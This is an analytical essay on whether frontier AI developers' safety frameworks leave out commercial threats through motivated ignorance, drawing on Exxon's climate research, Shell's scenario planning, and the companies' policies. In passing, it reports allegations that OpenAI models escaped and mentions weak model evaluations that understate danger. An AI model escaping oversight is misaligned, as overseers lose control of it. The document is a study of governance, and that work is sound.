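Accounts of failed companies also tend to understate how much their managers foresaw. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, notes that the usual accounts of Kodak blame inertia and claim that it underestimated the shift to digital photography. Yet Kodak spent billions of dollars on new businesses, including digital photography, and had the top market share in digital cameras in the mid-2000s. Companies can therefore fail even after they recognise a threat and spend heavily to prepare for it.

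### Exxon knew and told the public something else

Exxon's scientists began warning managers about global warming in the 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company researchers. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature projections, which Supran and colleagues compared with later temperatures.

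Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the counting method. A projection's "skill score" is 100% if it matched the observed warming perfectly and zero if it did no better than assuming no warming.

| Average | ExxonMobil projections, 1977–2003 | Academic and government projections, 1970–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 0.20°C ± 0.04°C | 0.19°C ± 0.03°C |
| Skill score | 67% | 69% |
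| Stated uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

The company's scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect.

Senior people had access to this work. In 1977 an Exxon scientist briefed the corporation's management committee. A 1982 briefing marked proprietary circulated widely among managers, and the corporate planning department appears to have been involved in its temperature forecast. Yet a 1988 internal memo recommended that the company publicly "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

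This is concealment rather than motivated ignorance, because Exxon paid for the research, circulated the findings to managers and then cast doubt on them in public. The concealment was incomplete, since Exxon's scientists also published in academic journals. Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in those companies. They disclose this, and others can check their numbers against the documents.

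Exxon may have concealed the science and also avoided asking what it meant for its own business. Five company studies estimated how much more carbon the world could release while limiting warming, which implied that some oil would have to stay in the ground. Supran and colleagues know of no case in which Exxon warned investors about this. They don't establish whether executives ever worked out which of the company's reserves would become worthless.

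### Shell studied a future it didn't want

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Studies that looked further ahead suggested that this assumption was wrong, so a small team turned to scenarios, which are detailed stories about several plausible futures. Wack, who helped to lead the team, explains how it worked in *Scenarios* (1985).

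The planners asked what each oil-producing country would want. No country had both plenty of oil and a use for all the money that oil could bring in. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could sensibly spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. The planners concluded that producers would limit supply and prices would rise sharply.

In September 1972 Shell's planners presented this future to its top managers, along with scenarios showing what it would take for business to continue as usual. One of these needed three miracles: huge discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to pump oil they didn't need to sell, and no wars or accidents. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30% in each region. If there were four regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all four would be less than 1%.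 By making the optimists state their assumptions, the planners gave managers something much harder to ignore than a gloomy forecast.

Even then, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. In 1973 the team became blunter, telling exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions and refiners that their industry would become low-growth. The Arab oil embargo began that October. Wack says Shell adjusted faster because it had given its national companies more freedom to respond.

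Wack was describing his own success, and others rate it less highly. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, notes that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the official price was almost twice that. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, adds that the early scenarios encouraged a costly investment in nuclear power, which Shell gave up in 1981. Madureira identifies three possible triggers of the crisis: Egypt's readiness for war, Arab interest in conserving oil, and an unbalanced market. Shell's planners had analysed the last two in depth but treated war as one of many possible accidents.

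In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2020) searched Shell's scenario archives and found almost nothing about the climate effects of burning fossil fuels until the late 1980s. She argues that Shell used scenarios partly to promote a future without limits on resources, and that later accounts turned them into a myth. The oil shock was an easier threat to study than climate change because Shell could still sell oil at the higher price, whereas a need to burn less oil threatened the product itself.

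Shell's planners told powerful managers that their plans were wrong before events forced the managers to listen, but keeping their attention was harder. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) report in *Living in the Futures* that Shell came close to closing the scenario operation at least three times and that top managers largely ignored its work in the 1980s. The planners responded by interviewing executives about their worries before writing anything. One head of the team held more than 100 interviews, each lasting three or four hours. An AI developer that wanted to study a collapse in its own sales would need a team with similar access and executives willing to let the team question their plans.

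### Who knew, who was asked, what they wrote and what they paid for

The mechanisms leave different evidence, though a company can show several of them at once.

| Explanation | Who knew of the threat | Whom managers consulted | What the company wrote | What it funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | People doing the work | Professionals, with little checking | The policy outsiders expected | Work that departs from the policy |
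| Fantasy document | Perhaps nobody | Planners who had to produce an answer | A detailed, untested plan | Little of what the plan requires |
| Structural secrecy | One team | Each team about its own part | Long reports below, short ones above | Local repairs |
| Threat rigidity | Senior managers | A shrinking circle | Instructions to cut costs and do the familiar | The established business |
| Dependence on customers | Often the engineers | The best current customers | Forecasts of a small market for the new product | Better versions of the old product |
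| Concealment | Experts and executives | The company's own experts | Accurate private reports and misleading public ones | Research into the threat |
| Motivated ignorance | People who suspected but didn't check | Nobody likely to bring bad news | Thorough answers to safer questions | No study of the threat, however cheap |

Spending is often the most revealing evidence, because writing a policy costs much less than carrying it out. But Polaroid spent heavily on digital imaging, so an investigator would need to know exactly what the spending was for. Knowing whom managers consulted is especially useful for telling structural secrecy from motivated ignorance. The division of work could explain why nobody at an AI developer had estimated the cost of its safety promises if the finance director had never heard of them, but not if the director had offered to do the estimate and an executive had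 refused.

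## Whether the gaps show motivated ignorance

Outsiders rarely know whom AI executives consulted or what they paid to study, so anyone who accuses the developers of motivated ignorance has to argue mainly from published texts. The accusation has five premises:

1. Free models that match paid ones, a halt to development and liability for serious harm are all plausible, and any of them could make a developer break its safety promises.
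2. The developers' planning documents omit these futures or treat them lightly.
3. The developers knew about these futures, or could easily have worked out what they would mean.
4. The gaps serve the developers' interests.
5. A wish to avoid the subject explains the gaps better than the alternatives do.

A company could meet the first four conditions even if it had studied all three futures carefully and kept the results secret. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether motive best explains the gaps.

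### The facts behind the accusation

The futures are plausible. The US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, free models already do some customers' work well enough, and ten states are suing OpenAI. These futures are most serious for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have little other income to pay for safeguards. For the other three developers, the clearest threat is a ban on training that would stop them from updating their filters.

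The grades for the five frameworks show how little the companies have published about their responses.

| Developer | Free models match paid ones | Voluntary pause | Ordered halt | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Omitted | Conditional | Omitted | Omitted |
| OpenAI | Omitted | Conditional | Omitted | Omitted |
| Google DeepMind | Omitted | Conditional | Omitted | Omitted |
| Meta | Omitted | Conditional | Omitted | Omitted |
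| xAI | Omitted | Conditional | Omitted | Omitted |

Anthropic's three omissions would rise to "mentioned" if its essays and prospectus counted. Meta has replaced the 2025 text behind its grades with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is more specific about pauses. The grade stays at "conditional", but only just, because one of the two ways a model can reach the top threshold still depends on whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

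The companies also had much of the information they needed. Anthropic has told investors about versions of all three threats. If similar models with few safeguards are already public, Google DeepMind takes that as a sign that its own model would add little risk. OpenAI reviews other companies' releases when deciding whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Staff who already follow rival models could easily ask how those models might affect the company's prices. In the frameworks, though, the companies use these comparisons only to decide how strict their own safeguards must be.

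A company can know about a threat to its business without knowing which safeguards it could still afford afterwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might have had a chance to find out, because the job includes reviewing major contracts for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy. But Anthropic's example of such a contract is a deployment partnership, so the officer may never have compared the company's computing contracts with the cost of its safety promises.

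Almost any omission helps a company somehow, so it is easy to show that the gaps serve the companies' interests. Silence avoids alarming lenders and giving plaintiffs something to quote. But a good plan would also help a company like Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful developer. In March 2026, GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested a simple addition, a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in Anthropic's roadmap. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no such minimum. The public would most need one in a bad year, when Anthropic would most value the freedom to cut staffing or investment.

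### Companies with different things to lose

If commercial motive explains the gaps, we should expect each company to avoid discussing the future that would hurt its own business but to write openly about the one that would hurt its rivals. Sellers of closed models would avoid discussing competition from free models and would warn readers about downloadable weights. Companies that give models away or sell chips would do the opposite.

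| Company | Main business | Should avoid | Should be frank about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Closed models | Free competition | Dangers of open weights |
| Meta before April 2026 | Advertising, with free models | Limits on releasing weights | Free competition |
| Nvidia | Chips | Any halt to development | Free competition |
| Moonshot | Services built on open-weight models | Bans on Chinese models | Free competition |

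The gaps in the frameworks mostly don't show motivated ignorance. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention open-weight models, although a warning about them would have done Anthropic no harm and might have hurt its cheapest competitors. Amodei instead gave that warning in his reply to the July 2026 open-weights letter.

Meta's first framework also went against the prediction. Meta (2025) set a "Do not release" threshold for models that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, which limited the open releases Meta was best known for. Meta did promote the benefits of openness, and in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) it credited outsiders' independent assessments of its models with helping it anticipate and reduce risk. But it doesn't appear to have mentioned in the framework that free models could ruin companies that charge for theirs.

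Meta then changed its strategy, which allows a comparison within one company. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy. Meta hoped to release later versions openly, according to The Next Web (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Meta tested Muse Spark under an updated safety framework.

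| Subject | 2025 framework | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights | Meta intends to keep doing so | One option among several |
| Top threshold | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Next threshold | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| What counts as a new danger | One that existing tools can't already cause | One that existing tools can't cause without general-purpose AI |
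| Loss of control over a model | Not covered | Covered |
| Free rivals, ordered halts, liability | No plan | No plan |

Some of these changes reflect the new product. Meta has dropped its promise to keep releasing weights and given the thresholds names that sound softer. The rule behind the top threshold has changed less. In both versions, Meta may not continue developing the model until it has adequate safeguards.

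Other changes make the framework stricter. For example, Meta now compares what people could do with its model to what they could do without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer discount a danger because a rival has released a model that poses it too. Meta may have found this easier to accept once its newest model was closed, because the argument that a danger already exists is more useful to a company that releases weights it can never recall.

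The framework therefore changed along with the business, but the same three futures are missing from both versions. This is weak evidence against motivated ignorance. Meta made its money from advertising throughout, so free competition never threatened Meta the way it threatens Anthropic.

Lobbying fits the prediction much better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most obvious reason not to sign the open-weights letter, and none of them signed it at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That was a slight overstatement, since Meta had already launched Muse Spark, which is closed, and Microsoft sells other developers' closed models through its cloud.

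OpenAI and Google signed within days, which a simple theory of self-interest didn't predict. Forlini (2026) asked in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* whether such support was genuine. Signing is easy, so the original list of signatories is probably better evidence of what the companies wanted than the final one.

Nvidia's position differs slightly from the one in the table. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". That suits Nvidia, which can sell chips to the makers of both. People from Nvidia also joined the security experts who asked the government in June to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). They may only have wanted the models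 for defence, but the request also fits a chip seller's interest in avoiding any halt.

Moonshot is hard to test because it isn't among the twelve developers with safety frameworks on METR's list. But Zhipu and MiniMax, which also give models away, disclosed threats to their business in their prospectuses, and so did Anthropic, whose business is very different. The type of document seems to predict its content better than the type of company does. Safety frameworks leave out commercial threats, prospectuses list them, and companies usually lobby for their own interests.

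An example with invented probabilities shows how much this comparison should matter. Suppose motive and the frameworks' limited purpose seem at first to be equally likely explanations for the gap. If limited purpose is the cause, a company that free competition wouldn't badly hurt has a 95% chance of leaving the subject out. If motive is the cause, the chance is only 50%, because such a company has nothing to hide and might want to draw attention to a rival's problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all left it out.

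| | Motive | Limited purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one such company is silent | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that all three are silent | 12.5% | 85.7% |
| Probability of the explanation afterwards | 13% | 87% |

This assumes the three companies decided independently, which they probably didn't. GovAI notes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If the three silences count as one piece of evidence, the probability of motive falls only to about 34%, instead of 13%.

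Even if the other developers copied the gap from Anthropic, Anthropic may have omitted the subject for commercial reasons. But when it wrote the first framework in September 2023, it had far less revenue to protect and no computing contracts comparable to its present ones. Commercial motives better explain why Anthropic left the gap in place through eight revisions than why it omitted the subject originally.

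### Four other explanations

Each of the main alternatives to motive predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Limited purpose | All frameworks omit commercial threats, and companies say why or cover them elsewhere |
| Legal caution | Companies avoid words that could become evidence, but estimate claims privately and lobby for protection |
| Collective action | Promises are weak where acting alone is costly and firm where it is cheap |
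| Private planning | Companies turn out to be prepared when one of these futures arrives |

Anthropic says it wants its policy to focus on the central measures against the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, not to cover every obligation it faces. This is a good reason for the gaps, because employees can follow a short policy more easily than a long one, and a finance department knows more about surviving a price war than a safety team does. It also explains why companies with such different businesses omit the same subjects.

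But the companies usually explain what they exclude. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had dropped persuasion from its framework because the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and said where it would handle the subject instead. Meta lists four tests that a danger must pass to be included. None of the five companies appears to explain why its framework leaves out how to pay for safeguards in a slump.

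The frameworks already address funding in good times. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee the allocation of sufficient resources to the policy. Meta's Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough staff, money and computing power. Both companies accept that safeguards need a budget but assume they will have the money. The frameworks' limited purpose is therefore a much better excuse for lacking a general bankruptcy plan than for lacking a plan to keep funding promised safeguards.

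**Legal caution** explains the silence about compensation fairly well, but not the silence about free models. It also doesn't fit well with how freely some of Anthropic's staff talk. In September 2026, weeks before the company published its prospectus, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) observes that no underwriter would want that headline just before a share sale. If lawyers can't prevent such statements, they probably don't control everything else Anthropic publishes about safety.

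Anthropic makes its promises about pauses conditional because it sees a collective action problem. It argues that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the February rewrite of its policy as an attempt to find the commitments with the most leverage now that policy and coordination look less promising. He wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point."

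The argument doesn't apply to the other gaps. Without anyone's cooperation, Anthropic could decide which safeguards it would fund first if sales fell, and list the training runs that its filters would need during a government halt. Writing down an order of priorities wouldn't put it at a disadvantage the way a large cash reserve might.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has a broader defence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. His main reason, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a company doesn't know enough in advance to choose binding promises wisely, and that Anthropic had sometimes chosen badly. The same reasoning applies to a slump. A list of essential safeguards written today might protect spending on an old filter when the money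 was needed more for a new model. But Anthropic could still name who would decide and what information they would need, without fixing the list.

There is some evidence that developers have planned for these futures in private. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky has said that he keeps a document on when he would favour a unilateral pause. OpenAI's reported interest in a reserve for claims and Anthropic's quick withdrawal of Fable 5 also suggest that somebody had thought about part of each problem. But one employee's notes aren't a company plan, and Anthropic had no reliable way to keep serving Americans during the June order.

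Nothing comparable has emerged about free competition. The strongest remaining case for motivated ignorance is therefore narrow. It rests on Anthropic and OpenAI not having said how they would pay for promised safeguards if their revenue collapsed. Motive could explain the omission, but it could also have happened because safety and finance teams each assumed the other was dealing with the question.

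### What people inside have described

Staff testimony could distinguish between these possibilities, but most of it concerns the technology's dangers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. State of AI quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. His account describes competitive pressure more than motivated ignorance.

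Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Hubinger, who still works there, agreed with Coxon the next day and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low. He also admitted that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. But the company employs people to work on that problem and discusses it constantly, so it clearly isn't avoiding the question. A missing plan doesn't by itself show motivated ignorance.

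In the most suggestive account, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's old promise to pause was binding. Some said Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. But the policy containing the promise always allowed revisions and made an exception if competitors were careless. Habryka argues that believing the promise was binding benefited these employees, because it made working at a company in the AI race easier to defend.

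This resembles self-deception, since the employees could have checked the exceptions. But Habryka is a critic recalling private conversations, and employees may honestly have expected the company to keep its word. Hubinger once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now says he meant that Anthropic had drawn clear lines, not that it would never move them.

Mowshowitz concluded in April 2026 that Anthropic would release its models almost regardless of the available safeguards. He promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. In November, Amodei announced a pause of at least six weeks, which is at least partial evidence against Mowshowitz's view, even though the policy didn't require the pause.

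Court records and employee letters so far add little evidence of motivated ignorance. California's allegations about OpenAI's escaping models concern technical failures, and *Pacing the Frontier* is about competitive pressure. Neither describes an executive who refused to study a possible collapse in revenue.

There is better evidence that a company's interests could affect how it judges its own models. GovAI reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Declaring it might have required Anthropic to add very expensive safeguards or pause.

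A developer can avoid an unwelcome answer by testing its models weakly. Anthropic itself disclosed in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Such omissions tend to make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and began tracking the problem.

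A harder case came in February 2026. On the 10th, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

Anthropic gained less from the change than the seemingly convenient timing might suggest. Crossing the old threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and it had already covered much of this in a published report on sabotage risks.

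Version 3.0 also allows a rough test of motivated ignorance, because it removed the general promise to pause. People who avoid a question because the answer threatens them should look into it more readily once the threat is gone. If fear of having to pause had been holding Anthropic back, it should have become more willing to say that a model had crossed a line. Yet in August METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the early warning threshold for automated research, and Anthropic still disagreed. Either the promise had not distorted Anthropic's judgement much, or the company had other reasons to prefer the same answer, such as its preparations to sell shares.
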